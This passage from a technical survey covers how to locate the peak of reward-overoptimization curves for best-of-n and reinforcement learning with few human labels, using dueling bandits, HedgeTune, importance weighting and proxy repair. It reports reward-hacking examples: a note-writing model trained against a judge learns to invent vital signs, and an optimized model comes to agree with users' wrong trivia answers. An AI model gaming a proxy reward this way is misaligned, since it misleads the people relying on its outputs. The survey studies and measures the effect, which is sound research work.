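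The best algorithm, RMED, needed 80% fewer labels than uniform sampling. It estimates how plausible each system is as the Condorcet winner, uses these estimates to choose one system, and compares it with the opponent most likely to beat it. The number of labels RMED needed grew in proportion to the number of systems, while the number uniform sampling needed grew with the square of the number of systems. On the paraphrasing dataset, which has 28 systems, RMED needed 24,132 labels and uniform sampling needed 825,211.

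The most relevant dataset contains OpenAI's TL;DR summaries from the experiments by Stiennon and colleagues. It covers 11 systems with 3, 6 or 12 billion parameters and different training methods. On this dataset, RMED reduced the number of labels needed from 5,893 to 1,162.

A search along an overoptimization curve probably wouldn't save as much, because RMED's saving is measured against uniform sampling of all pairs, which is a weak baseline. Eleven systems form 55 pairs, and only 10 of those include the best system. Someone who already knew the best system and compared only those 10 pairs would avoid 82% of the comparisons, almost exactly RMED's saving on this dataset. Few experimenters searching a curve would compare every pair. They would compare neighbouring settings, or compare every setting with the current leader.

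The systems were also easier to tell apart than neighbouring settings on a curve. Even if all 1,162 labels had gone to the top two systems, identifying the better one 95% of the time would require a gap of about 0.1 in log-odds. The gap between n = 32 and n = 16 on the worked curve is a tenth of that, so separating them would take roughly 90 times as many labels. The simulations may also have made the task look easier than it was. The dataset has only 4,809 judgments, or about 87 per pair, so each observed win rate has a standard error of about five percentage points. Treating these observed rates as the true ones can turn a near-tie into a clear difference.

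A real study also could not have stopped at 1,162 labels. Mohankumar and Khapra knew which system ranked first in the dataset, so they could check when each algorithm had found it. An experimenter who doesn't know the answer needs a stopping rule with a valid error rate, which requires more labels.

They also tried replacing some human labels with automatic metrics, which reduced the number of human labels still needed by 89% on average. This average excludes the TL;DR summaries, where every metric they tested predicted human choices worse than random guessing. Replacing human labels with the proxy reward would be especially unwise in a study of overoptimization, because the purpose is to find where that reward stops being a good guide.

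### Using the order of the settings

RMED treats the systems as an unordered list, but on a curve, each comparison also shows which direction is uphill. Dueling convex optimization uses this information. Theorists usually describe it as minimizing a bowl-shaped function, which is equivalent to maximizing a hill-shaped one.

*Dueling Convex Optimization with General Preferences* (Saha, Koren and Mansour, 2022) uses a simple search that compares two points on opposite sides of the current guess, moves towards the winner and repeats. On the optimization axis, this is the Kiefer-Wolfowitz method with one vote in place of two separate measurements, so it benefits from direct comparison. In the earlier example, with ten rounds of 100 labels, the final error in d* was 0.15. Direct comparisons at the same spacing would reduce it to about 0.07.

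The theoretical rates depend on how reliable raters are when two settings are close. Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012), in *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization*, assume that a comparison is correct with a probability of at least

1/2 + μ|gap|^(κ-1)

If κ = 1, raters are equally reliable however small the gap, and the value loss can shrink exponentially with the number of comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a rater picks the better setting with probability of about 1/2 + gap/4 when the gap is small, so κ = 2. The value loss then shrinks only as T^(-1/2) after T comparisons, so halving it takes four times as many labels. Jamieson and colleagues prove that no method can beat this rate over the whole class of smooth curves with a minimum amount of curvature. Numerical scores give the same rate, so asking raters for preferences instead does not worsen it.

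Saha and colleagues reach the same rate without a line search. For smooth curves that can be almost flat around the peak, their method may need 16 times as many labels to halve the loss. If the curve really is quadratic, wide comparisons do better than either figure, because the error in d* falls as T^(-1/2) and the value loss is proportional to the square of that error.

Recent work mostly extends these rates to harder problems. *Continuum-armed Bandit Optimization with Batch Pairwise Comparison Oracles* (2025) proves that total regret grows as √T for smooth curves with enough curvature, the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors. *Online Convex Optimization with Dueling Feedback* (Lu, Jadav and colleagues, 2026) obtains √T regret under similar conditions even if the curve changes between comparisons, as it might when raters' standards drift.

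Some results achieve much faster convergence rates under assumptions that don't fit human labelling near a peak, where raters choosing between n = 16 and n = 32 pick the better setting barely more than half the time. *Faster Convergence with Multiway Preferences* (2023) assumes a fixed error rate for every comparison, and *Near-Optimal Smooth Convex Optimization with a Comparison Oracle* (2026) assumes in its main analysis that comparisons are always correct.

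Preferential Bayesian optimization uses the order of the settings differently, by starting with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over possible curves in which nearby settings usually have similar quality. Each label makes the curves that agree with it more probable, and a rule called an acquisition function chooses the next pair to compare. *Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (González, Dai and colleagues, 2017) introduced the framework and reported that it needed "drastically fewer comparisons" to find the optimum.

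A comparison reveals only a difference in quality, so the quality of both settings can remain very uncertain after a label, as *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback* (2026) points out. Acquisition rules made for numerical measurements therefore need changing. One option is the knowledge gradient, which estimates how much the next label is likely to improve the method's final recommended setting. This fits a developer's aim of keeping value loss small. The calculation had seemed intractable for comparisons until Wu and Gardner (2026), in *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning*, derived an exact formula. Their method often did better than existing rules in benchmarks, though they also describe a case where it is limited.

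This approach is a compromise between fitting one formula and assuming nothing about the curve's shape. Labels at n = 4 and n = 1,024 still help estimate quality at n = 32, but how much depends on how smooth the experimenter assumes the curve is. The theoretical guarantees are also less settled. *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that several earlier methods, including the one from 2017, have no guarantees, and that one published guarantee may be vacuous under some common smoothness assumptions.

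A team can also adapt a search designed for separate measurements to use direct comparisons. Ailon and colleagues show how to do this with an ordinary bandit by letting it choose one side of each pair and counting a win as its payoff. The other side is drawn from the choices the bandit made in an earlier stage. UniTT, the single-peaked method from Poiani and colleagues, is especially easy to adapt because it already picks a leader and a neighbour at every step. Comparing those two directly would fit their result that only the peak and its neighbours matter in the end, but their error guarantee would need a new proof.

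### When raters disagree or see no difference

Preferences can form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. No single quality scale can describe such results. Gharat and colleagues found cycles in two of their four Chatbot Arena datasets. In one, Gemini 2.0 Flash beat Gemini 1.5 Pro, which beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which beat Gemini 2.0 Flash. Yet all four datasets had a Condorcet winner, as did all 13 in *Active Evaluation*. Some cycles may be noise, such as the one among text-to-image models, which depends on win rates of 51 and 52%.

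A cycle can arise even if every rater is consistent. Suppose three equal groups rank the settings, best first, as 16, 32, 64; 32, 64, 16; and 64, 16, 32. Then 16 beats 32, 32 beats 64, and 64 beats 16, each by two to one. But the third group prefers both ends of the range to the middle, which is odd for people judging increasing optimization. If every rater's preferences have a single peak along the axis, the median voter theorem from social choice theory rules out cycles among majority preferences. It also makes the median rater's favourite the Condorcet winner, provided that raters are about equally decisive.

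If there is no Condorcet winner, an experimenter can look for the Copeland winner, which beats the most other settings. Algorithms that look for the Copeland winner still work when there is a Condorcet winner, but they can need more labels. One of them, DTS, needed 1,354 labels on the TL;DR summaries, compared with 1,162 for RMED, and seven times as many as RMED on the paraphrasing dataset. Another choice is the Borda winner, which has the highest average win rate. That average depends on which opponents are in the study, so adding several heavily overoptimized settings could change the winner.

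Ties between responses are easier to handle, because each can count as half a win. This gives the same average score as breaking ties with a coin toss, but with less noise. If half the comparisons between two evenly matched settings are ties, it halves the variance of the score. Ties made up 52% of the judgments in one of Mohankumar and Khapra's grammar datasets, but the TL;DR data had none. Forcing raters to choose adds noise when they see no difference, though it may also reveal slight preferences that a tie option would hide.

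Near-ties between two settings are hard to resolve, and no finite number of labels can separate settings with exactly equal win rates. Busa-Fekete and colleagues describe methods that accept any setting within a chosen tolerance of the best. This is usually the right goal for a developer choosing what to ship.

Differences in strictness between raters matter less in direct comparisons than in numerical scores, because a strict rater is equally strict with both responses. But if raters who like long answers mostly label one pair of settings and raters who like short answers mostly label another, the bandit may treat the difference in taste as a difference between settings. Assigning raters to pairs at random within each round prevents this. Raters can still work in parallel, since Mohankumar and Khapra found that the algorithms performed well when answers arrived out of order. If groups of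 raters consistently prefer different settings, more labels will not resolve the disagreement, and the team has to decide whose preferences to serve.

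## Labelling responses by proxy score instead of by setting

When best-of-16 and best-of-32 share a pool of responses, they return the same response half the time, so a judgment of that response counts for both. Judgments can be shared across every n in the same way, because best-of-n always draws from the same pool and raising n only changes how often it returns a response of a given rank. If raters establish how good the responses are at each rank, we can calculate the quality at every n, including values nobody planned to test.

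Let r(u) be the average true quality of responses at proxy percentile u, the same 0-to-1 rank as in the derivation of the KL formula. Since best-of-n has density nuⁿ⁻¹ over these percentiles, its average quality is

V(n) = ∫₀¹ r(u) · nuⁿ⁻¹ du

The function r(u) is the same for every n, but the weight of each label changes with n. A label at the 97th percentile gets a weight of 3.7 in the estimate for n = 4, 12.4 for n = 30 and practically zero for n = 1,024, because nearly all the responses selected at n = 1,024 rank higher.

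### Computing the curve from one pool

With a finite pool, the calculation is exact. Suppose a prompt has N responses, sorted from the lowest proxy reward to the highest, and we pick n of them at random. The response ranked i is the best of those picked if the other n - 1 all come from the i - 1 responses below it. The chance of this is

C(i - 1, n - 1) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. In a pool of four responses with n = 2, there are six possible pairs, and the responses ranked 1 to 4 win 0, 1, 2 and 3 of them. Their weights are therefore 0, 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. For n = 3, the top response gets 3/4 and the next one 1/4. Multiplying each response's quality by its weight and adding up gives the quality at that n, and averaging over prompts gives one point on the curve.

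*WebGPT* introduced this estimator because the obvious method, running best-of-n repeatedly, uses n responses for each measurement and can't reuse them for another n. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* recommends it for tracking how true quality changes with optimization. In WebGPT, the quality scores came from a second reward model trained on separate data, and predicted human preferences well up to n = 64. The researchers expected the predictions to become too optimistic at large n, because heavy selection would eventually exploit the second model's errors too.

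### Getting the scores from human preferences

The formula requires a quality score for each response, but raters usually compare two responses. One solution is to pair the response at percentile u with a random response from the starting model to the same prompt. Then r(u) is the chance that the response at percentile u wins, and V(n) is exactly the win rate of best-of-n over the starting model. This method only averages win rates, so it doesn't require the Bradley-Terry model. The analyst can convert V(n) to log-odds at the end, but can't convert each response separately, because a response with a single vote has an observed win rate of 0 or 1 and therefore infinite log-odds.

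These labels describe responses, so they remain valid if the developer replaces the reward model and the ranking changes. Gui and colleagues used this in an experiment where several reward models ranked the same 256 answers to each of 500 math problems. One of them, Tulu, did best at n = 64 when it saw both the question and the answer. When it saw only the answer, the peak moved to n = 4, and accuracy had fallen by six percentage points at n = 256. The researchers could draw both curves from the same correctness labels. With human raters, the old labels would be less useful for a new ranking, because a study labels only part of the pool, and responses near the top of the old ranking may be scattered through the new one.

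### HedgeTune

Khalaf and colleagues, in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, turn the formula for V(n) into a method for finding the peak, called HedgeTune. It takes a set of responses with both proxy and true scores and works as follows:

1. Rank the responses by proxy reward and replace each score by its percentile u.
2. Use the true scores at those percentiles as an estimate of r(u).
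3. Treat n as a continuous number and find where the slope of V(n) is zero. The derivative of nuⁿ⁻¹ with respect to n is (1 + n ln u)uⁿ⁻¹, so the equation to solve is

∫₀¹ r(u)(1 + n ln u)uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0

4. Solve it with a standard method such as bisection, and round n to the nearest whole number.

The factor 1 + n ln u is positive for percentiles above e^(-1/n) and negative below. For n = 30 the dividing line is at 96.7%, so the equation compares the quality of roughly the top 3% of responses with the quality of the rest. Raising n shifts selection towards the top group. At the peak, the two groups have equal weighted average quality, so a slight shift doesn't change the overall average.

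One of the paper's examples is simple enough to check by hand. Let r(u) be proportional to u¹²(1 - u), so that quality rises until about the 92nd percentile and then falls to zero. V(n) is then proportional to n/((n + 12)(n + 13)), which is highest at n = √156, or about 12.5. Best-of-12 and best-of-13 have exactly the same value.

A solution of the equation can also be a minimum. Khalaf and colleagues observed some curves that fell or stayed level before rising at large n, and others that fell from the start, for which the best choice is n = 1. Their theorem that the curve has at most one turning point implies that the equation has at most one solution, but it doesn't determine whether that solution is a maximum or a minimum. A developer should plot the whole curve, which can be computed from the same scores, before trusting the solver.

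In their first experiment, the researchers had a language model with 1.4 billion parameters write 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post from the TL;DR dataset. They treated a reward model's scores as the true quality. To create a misleading proxy, they copied these scores but reversed the order of the best 5, 10, 15 or 20% of the summaries. They then measured how often the selected summary beat a random one by at least 10% in true score. This rate rose and then fell, and HedgeTune found the peak each time. Because the researchers had built the decline into the proxy, the experiment tests the solver but gives no evidence about how real reward models fail.

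The second experiment used the dataset from Coste and colleagues, which has 1,000 prompts from AlpacaFarm and 12,600 responses to each. AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences, provided the true scores. The researchers trained small proxy models on 10,000 to 80,000 of AlpacaRM's preferences, flipping a quarter of the labels for some models, and used the proxies to rank the responses to 800 prompts. Where quality rose and then fell as n increased, they could locate the best n. They could also keep n large and soften the selection, so that the highest-scoring response was more likely to be chosen but not certain to be. With the right amount of softening, this reached the same peak quality as the best n.

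Neither experiment used human ratings. The second had about 10 million true scores, so noise hardly mattered. The results therefore don't show how well HedgeTune would work with a thousand human votes. Khalaf and colleagues suggest that a larger reward model or a language model acting as a judge could supply the true scores in practice. They add that a developer with only preference data can still find a good n by ordinary search.

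Gui and colleagues provide a stricter test, because they chose n on one half of the data and checked it on the other. They used public sets of 32 responses per prompt, each automatically checked for correctness, and combined 13 reward models with five tasks. In six of the 65 combinations, all of which involved writing code, the top eighth of responses by proxy reward was worse than average. In those six, choosing n from the labelled half raised accuracy on the other half by about nine percentage points over best-of-32. The average gain over all 65 was below one point, because most curves were still rising or level at n = 32.

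The two-group fit from Yano and colleagues needs no labels, but it assumes that the higher-scoring group contains the correct answers. A reward model that gives its highest scores to wrong answers would break this assumption. Gui and colleagues tried to predict where a limit on n would help from the spread of the top scores alone, and this did worse than guessing.

### Why evenly spread labels fail

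HedgeTune's sum assumes that the true scores are spread evenly over the percentiles. That is fine for 10 million scores from a reward model but very wasteful for human labels. At n = 100, about 63% of the selected responses come from the top 1% of the pool, but only 10 of 1,000 evenly spread labels would fall there.

To see what the labels are worth, note that the estimate of V(n) gives a label at percentile u a weight of w = nuⁿ⁻¹. The weights average 1, and the variance of the estimate is proportional to the average of w², which is

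∫₀¹ n²u²ⁿ⁻² du = n²/(2n - 1)

If raters labelled the outputs of best-of-n directly, every label would have the same weight and this average would be 1. So N evenly spread labels are worth only

N(2n - 1)/n²

direct ones, a number called the effective sample size. For N = 1,000 and n = 100, it is 20. For large n it is close to 2N/n, so it halves every time n doubles. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) covers the general case, in which the loss depends on the chi-squared divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of interest is from the one that supplied the samples.

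Labelling only the outputs of one setting causes a different problem, which is that estimates of quality at weaker settings can be very noisy. If all the labels come from best-of-n, we can estimate quality at best-of-m by weighting each label by the ratio of the two densities. The average squared weight is m²/(n(2m - n)), which grows without limit as m falls towards n/2. At m = 100, labels from best-of-30 are worth about half as many labels taken directly from best-of-100. At m = 15 or below, the variance of the estimate is infinite, because a few low-ranked responses must represent a large part of the pool.

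### Labelling more heavily near the top

A good design has to cover every n that might be the peak. Each doubling of n halves the part of the pool that matters. This suggests spreading the labels evenly over successive halvings. For each label, pick a number m at random between 1 and the largest n of interest, evenly on a logarithmic scale, and then pick a percentile with density muᵐ⁻¹. If M is the largest n, averaging over m gives the labelling density

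g(u) = (1 - uᴹ⁻¹) / (ln M · ln(1/u))

Except at the very top, this is roughly proportional to 1/(1 - u). The weight of a label in the estimate for n becomes nuⁿ⁻¹/g(u). When n is well below M, the average squared weight is close to

ln M · n²/(2n - 1)²

which approaches (ln M)/4 and hardly depends on n. The effective sample size is therefore about 4N/ln M over most of the range. With M = 1,024, that is 58% of the labels. The table shows what 1,000 labels are worth under three designs.

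| n to estimate | Evenly over percentiles | All from best-of-30 | Evenly over halvings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 438 | 0 | 442 |
| 30 | 66 | 1,000 | 555 |
| 100 | 20 | 510 | 545 |
| 1,024 | 2 | 58 | 224 |

The last design puts about 420 of the 1,000 labels in the top 1% of responses and about 115 in the top 0.1%. The analyst divides each label's contribution by g(u) to use it in HedgeTune. Reaching n = 1,024 requires at least 1,024 scored responses per prompt. For 1,000 prompts, that would take nearly 60 GPU hours at the rate Coste and colleagues reported.

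Reusing labels reduces the number needed even more when comparing settings, because the same labels enter both estimates and much of the error cancels. With labels spread over halvings, the gap between n = 16 and n = 32 has a variance of about 2/N in log-odds. Dividing the labels equally among eight settings and comparing each with the starting model gives 64/N. Direct comparisons with a shared pool give 1/N, but only for that pair. Even with reused labels, separating these two settings by two standard errors would take about 75,000 labels, so reuse doesn't solve the problem of a flat peak.

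The same calculation gives the standard error of the peak's location, d*. On the worked curve, it is roughly 0.4 with 1,000 labels spread over halvings and about 1.2 with the labels spread evenly over percentiles. The best two-setting design achieved 0.14 by relying on the quadratic formula. HedgeTune's equation uses no formula for the curve, so nearly all its information comes from responses that best-of-n would select near the peak. A team that trusts the formula can fit it to the estimates of V(n) from the pool, as long as the fit accounts for correlated errors between estimates at different n, which share labels.

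### Repairing the proxy instead

If raters will examine the highest-scored responses anyway, the developer could use their labels to correct the proxy. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) studies which outputs to label for this purpose. Its proxy is a judge, a language model with instructions for scoring outputs. The developer collects true scores for a small number of outputs, uses them to revise the judge, and then optimizes the model against the revised judge.

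Labelling ordinary outputs of the starting model can miss the judge's worst mistakes, because the outputs the judge overrates may be rare until optimization makes them common. Evenly spread percentiles have the same problem. The researchers prove that the quality lost by using the revised judge is limited by its remaining error on the kind of outputs that raters labelled, multiplied by coverage. Coverage is the largest factor by which a possible final model could make an output more common than it was in the labelling.

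Their method, envelope sampling, keeps the coverage factor as small as possible. For each output, it takes the highest probability that any plausible final model would give it, then rescales these values to add up to one. A final model counts as plausible if it comes from optimizing against a reward close enough to the current judge. In practice, the developer optimizes a model against the current judge, draws outputs from it, and keeps the rarer ones more often. The guarantee assumes that the true reward is also close to the judge, which the researchers admit usually can't be verified.

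They work out the number of labels for a simplified case. The starting model produces K different bad outputs with a total probability of ε, the judge overrates all of them, and each label corrects the judge only on the labelled output. Envelope sampling finds every bad output with probability at least 1 - δ after 2(K + 1)log(K/δ) labels. Any method needs on the order of K log K labels to succeed reliably, and sampling from the starting model needs about 1/ε times as many. With K = 100, ε = 1% and δ = 5%, about 1,500 labels are enough with envelope sampling, while 7,000 are too few when sampling from the starting model. A real reward model also learns from labels on similar outputs, so it could need far fewer with either method.

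Dandapanthula and colleagues first tested the method on clinical notes. A small language model wrote notes from transcripts of doctor-patient conversations, and a judge scored how complete they were. The judge rewarded notes that recorded vital signs such as blood pressure, even if the model had made them up. GPT-5.6 Terra supplied the true scores in place of physicians. Another model rewrote the judge's instructions using eight labelled notes, and the researchers then trained the note-writing model against the new judge.

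When the eight notes came from the starting model, the share of notes with at least three invented vital signs rose from 1.6% to 19.8% after 128 training updates, and quality fell from 0.651 to 0.563 on a scale from 0 to 1. With envelope samples, the share was 1.0% and quality was 0.658. But labelling ordinary outputs of the judge-optimized model, without favoring the rare ones, did about as well. After 64 updates, quality was 0.680 with this method and 0.666 with envelope sampling. Each method picked 24 notes over three runs, and 17 of them were the same. Most of the benefit in this task came from labelling an optimized model's outputs, which needs no new theory.

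Their second experiment used trivia questions for which a user had suggested a wrong answer, and the judge rewarded agreeing with the user. The model chose between the right answer and the user's, so the researchers could calculate the effect of optimization exactly. The starting model was wrong 3.1% of the time, and optimizing against the original judge raised this to 37.7%. After 256 labels on the starting model's answers, the error rate was still above 33%, while 256 envelope labels reduced it to 2.1%. Labelling all 116 possible answers to the 58 questions took 450 envelope draws on average, compared with more than 14,000 draws from the starting model.

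Labels from the judge-optimized model brought the error down to 4.8%, so favoring rare outputs helped somewhat here. Favoring rare outputs helped most in a simulation where the judge overrated four bad outputs to very different degrees. The optimized model mostly produced the most overrated one, so labels on its outputs corrected that mistake but not the other three.

A successful repair changes the proxy ranking, so the n chosen for the old judge may no longer be at the peak, and the developer may need to find a new one. In the trivia experiment, 64 envelope labels left an error of 4.5% at the weakest optimization tested and 47% at eight times that strength. A team that repairs the proxy should also hold back some labels to measure the new curve, since a judge revised to fit particular outputs will look better on those outputs than on others.

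### What carries over to reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has no simple counterpart to the best-of-n density nuⁿ⁻¹. To reuse labels on the starting model's responses, an analyst would have to weight each response by the ratio of its probabilities under the trained and starting models. These probabilities are available from the models, but the ratios vary enormously when the models are far apart. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows that such reweighting generally needs about e^KL samples to be accurate. For best-of-100, e^KL is about 37. In OpenAI's experiments with tasks such as summarization, reinforcement learning typically reached a KL of around 10 before true quality began to fall, and e¹⁰ is about 22,000.

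In theory, percentile labels could still work. The ideal solution of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty reweights responses only by their proxy reward, so it also has a density over percentiles. Khalaf and colleagues approximate it with Best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of responses, μ + 1 on average, and keeps the one with the highest score. If the proxy scores are evenly distributed, its KL is within 0.007 of the ideal solution's at the same average proxy reward. HedgeTune can find the best μ from the same scored pool. But Choi and colleagues found that a trained model can fall well short of the ideal solution. At a KL of 10, the pool would also need responses as rare as the best of 60,000.

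Reusing labels between neighbouring checkpoints is more realistic. If the KL between two checkpoints is 0.5, e^KL is only 1.6, and a modest number of labels from one can help evaluate the other. The developer can estimate this KL from samples before paying any raters, but must measure it directly between the two checkpoints, because two models at the same distance from the starting model can be very different from each other. Labelling outputs from several checkpoints along the run, and reweighting each label only to nearby checkpoints, would be the closest equivalent to spreading labels over halvings of the pool.

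## Whether the curve has one peak and follows the formula when people judge

The methods that save the most labels all rely on assumptions about the curve's shape. Fitted formulas and response-surface designs assume that quality follows a particular function of d, while interval searches and single-peaked bandits assume that it rises to one maximum and then falls. Both assumptions are based mostly on experiments without human raters. A published theorem that the best-of-n curve has at most one turning point is false as stated, but a weaker version is true and shows what a team would have to check.

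### The one-turning-point theorem

The theorem in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* states that, as n grows, the average true quality of best-of-n either moves in one direction throughout or has exactly one turning point. The only condition on true quality is that it is bounded and never negative. Khalaf and colleagues conclude that average true quality can only rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise (which they call reward grokking).

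A simple example contradicts this. Suppose raters like the responses between the 40th and 80th proxy percentiles, and also those in the top 1%, but nothing else. Give the responses they like a quality of 1 and the others 0. The highest of n draws lies below percentile u with probability uⁿ, so the average quality of best-of-n is

V(n) = 0.8ⁿ - 0.4ⁿ + 1 - 0.99ⁿ

| n | 1 | 2 | 5 | 15 | 100 | 1,024 |
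|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V(n) | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 1.00 |

Quality rises, falls and rises again, so the curve has two turning points. Replacing the sudden jumps in quality with steep slopes would barely change V(n), so the jumps don't cause the two turning points.

The error is in how the proof uses Samuel Karlin's variation-diminishing property. If a fixed function of u changes sign k times between 0 and 1, its average under the best-of-n weights nuⁿ⁻¹ changes sign at most k times as n varies. Raising n shifts the weight steadily towards the top percentiles, and averaging this way can remove sign changes but can't add any.

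The slope of V(n) is the weighted average of r(u)(1/n + ln u), where r(u) is the average quality at percentile u. This product changes sign only once, at u = e^(-1/n), and Khalaf and colleagues infer that the slope also changes sign at most once. But that inference requires the function to be the same for every n, and this product changes sign at the 61st percentile for n = 2, the 94th for n = 15 and the 99th for n = 100.

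### A condition that does guarantee one peak

Integrating by parts gives the slope in a more useful form:

V′(n) = ∫₀¹ r′(u) · uⁿ ln(1/u) du

Here r′(u), the slope of quality by percentile, doesn't depend on n. Suppose quality is single-peaked, rising up to some proxy percentile c and falling above it. Dividing V′(n) by cⁿ replaces uⁿ with (u/c)ⁿ without changing the sign. As n grows, (u/c)ⁿ shrinks below c, where r′ is positive, and grows above c, where r′ is negative. The whole integral therefore keeps falling, so it can cross zero only once, from positive to negative. The best-of-n curve then has at most one peak and no trough.

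More generally, the best-of-n curve never has more turning points than r(u). In the example, both have two. The result also covers the ideal solution of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, which reweights responses only by their proxy reward. It doesn't cover a real training run, where the model can also change in ways unrelated to proxy reward.

In the same formula, the weight u ln(1/u) at n = 1 is zero at the lowest and highest percentiles and largest at the 37th, so whether light optimization helps depends mainly on the middle of the pool. This is a problem for Khalaf and colleagues' shortcut, which predicts the curve's shape from the slope of r(u) at those two extremes. The slope at the very top does determine what happens once n is large enough, but that n may be larger than anyone would use.

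A single peak in r(u) is plausible for one kind of prompt but less plausible for a mixture. Suppose half the prompts have their good responses between the 40th and 80th percentiles, and the other half have them in the top 1%. Quality by percentile has at most one peak for either kind of prompt, but the average over all prompts is half the example above, with the same two turning points. A reward model that works well for chat but badly for code could produce something similar. Choosing n separately for each kind of prompt would then be better than looking for one overall peak.

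A team can examine r(u) directly by having people label responses from different proxy percentiles. If it spreads 1,000 labels evenly over successive halvings of the pool, each halving gets about 100, and its average win rate has a standard error of five percentage points. The team would easily detect the dip in the example, but not a dip of a few percentage points.

### Human ratings of summaries

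The clearest evidence of a decline from human judges is still the reinforcement learning experiment by Stiennon and colleagues, and it is strong. Light optimization against an early version of their reward model improved the summaries, but heavy optimization, which reached a KL of 250, made them worse.

The raters' verdict is much weaker evidence about where the peak was or what formula the curve followed. The error bars show one standard error, so 95% intervals would be about twice as wide. The last model, at a KL of 250, was also very far out. If the peak was near a KL of 10, as in OpenAI's later experience with such tasks, that model was five times as far from the start as the peak was on the d axis. With a peak there, the reinforcement learning law predicts that quality returns to its starting level at a KL of about 74 and, by 250, falls below that level by three times the height of the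 peak. The raters' verdict agrees with this prediction, but it would agree with almost any formula that keeps bending down.

Stiennon and colleagues also had raters evaluate best-of-n, with n up to 2,048. They compared three learned reward models with ROUGE, an automatic score based on word overlap with a reference summary. With ROUGE, the preference rate peaked sooner and at a much lower value. For the learned reward models, they report only that the data suggest a slower decline than with ROUGE. Because n = 2,048 is only 2.6 on the d axis, these curves had far less room to fall than the reinforcement learning curve.

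They found that, at the same average proxy reward, raters judged summaries from best-of-n and reinforcement learning about equally good, although the reinforcement learning models had a higher KL. Gao and colleagues later found much the same with a gold reward model. The human ratings therefore give no reason to expect a single curve plotted against KL to fit both methods.

Their public dataset contains another small best-of-n experiment. To train a later reward model, the researchers collected the following comparisons with human-written summaries:

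| Setting | Starting model | n = 8 | n = 64 | n = 128 | n = 256 | n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 1,335 | 393 | 52 | 602 | 307 | 52 |

A quadratic in d fitted to these labels would estimate β with a standard error of about 0.10, if the starting model's summaries were sampled in the same way as the others. A bend as strong as the worked curve's (β = 0.25) would then be 2.5 standard errors from zero, so the data could show that quality stops rising steadily. They couldn't test the curve's shape, because the estimate at n = 512 alone has a standard error of 0.28. The dataset also includes 582 direct comparisons of n = 128 with n = 256, but their standard error is 0.08, twice the gap between those settings on the worked curve.

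### Crowdworkers and label noise

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, tracked human-rated quality on a wider range of requests. They trained a reward model on 10,000 human comparisons and used it to optimize a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's language model, LLaMA. Crowdworkers then compared its answers with those of an OpenAI model on 805 instructions, at $242 per model tested. The tests included best-of-n with n = 4, 16, 128 and 1,024, and reinforcement learning checkpoints after 40, 80 and 200 steps. The researchers report that win rates rose and then fell, peaking at around n = 16 for best-of-n and at 40 to 80 steps for reinforcement learning.

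The published win rates for best-of-n show that quality rises at first, but they don't establish that it later falls. The starting model won 44.3% of its comparisons, best-of-16 won 51% and best-of-1,024 won 50.7%. With 805 labels, each figure has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points, so the rise from the starting model to best-of-16 is 2.7 standard errors of the difference. The fall from n = 16 to n = 1,024 is 0.3 points, with a 95% interval from a rise of 4.6 points to a fall of 5.2. That interval includes both no change and the fall of about 4.4 points on the worked curve between those settings.

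Answer length complicates both curves. The crowdworkers preferred the longer of two answers 62% of the time. Average length rose from 278 characters for the starting model to 565 for best-of-16 and 680 for best-of-128. In reinforcement learning, it fell from 683 characters after 40 steps to 496 after 200. Some of the late decline in win rate may therefore reflect the crowdworkers' preference for longer answers. Stiennon and colleagues adjusted for length by adding the log ratio of the two lengths to the logistic regression that estimates quality. Fitting a curve with and without this term would show how much the peak depends on length.

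Dubois and colleagues also looked for the cause of the decline by replacing the crowdworkers with 13 simulated annotators, each a combination of a language model and a prompt. When they flipped a quarter of the preferences used to train the reward model, best-of-n win rates rose to a peak and then fell. Without the flips, win rates kept rising with n, whether the preferences came from all 13 annotators or from GPT-4 alone. Label noise accounted for most of the decline. Of the flip rates they tried (0, 17.5, 25 and 35%), 25% was the lowest that produced a decline.

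The noise matters because it makes the reward model worse, and the simulated judges who compared the final answers had no added noise. A team that cleans up its preference data might therefore find no peak in its usual range of n. But overoptimization can happen without noise, since Gao and colleagues trained their proxies on noiseless labels and still saw quality fall.

Human annotators disagree more often than one set of simulated annotators and less often than the other. Dubois and colleagues measured how often a single annotation differed from the majority of three others, and found a rate of 35% for people, 26% for the simulated annotators without flips and 43% for those with flips. The simulations therefore don't show whether ordinary human preferences are noisy enough to produce a decline by n = 1,024.

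### Repeated ratings at the start of the curve

In the most recent work with human ratings, Choi and colleagues predicted quality gains from repeated ratings of summaries, translations and stories. Adding a curvature term reduced the average prediction error by 34% for summaries and 26% for translations. The reduction for stories was only 6%, and its interval included zero. More flexible formulas hardly changed the error, so at low KL a quadratic in d describes human judgment well.

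Their theorem already implies this for almost any smooth relationship between proxy reward and quality, so the good fit isn't evidence about the peak. Of the 2,101 best-of-n results the researchers calculated, only four had a KL low enough for their method, all for n = 2 on data where most items shared the top proxy score. The ratings also show little sign of a downturn. A method that assumes quality never falls as proxy reward rises predicted the gains about as well as theirs did.

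### Curves of other shapes

Automatic scoring makes large samples practical, so it shows more clearly which curve shapes can occur. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) tested a small Llama model on reasoning questions with known answers, using a reward model to choose among up to 512 attempts. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at 512 attempts. On a harder set of varied reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. The 95% intervals extend no more than 1.2 points from each figure, so both declines are well established.

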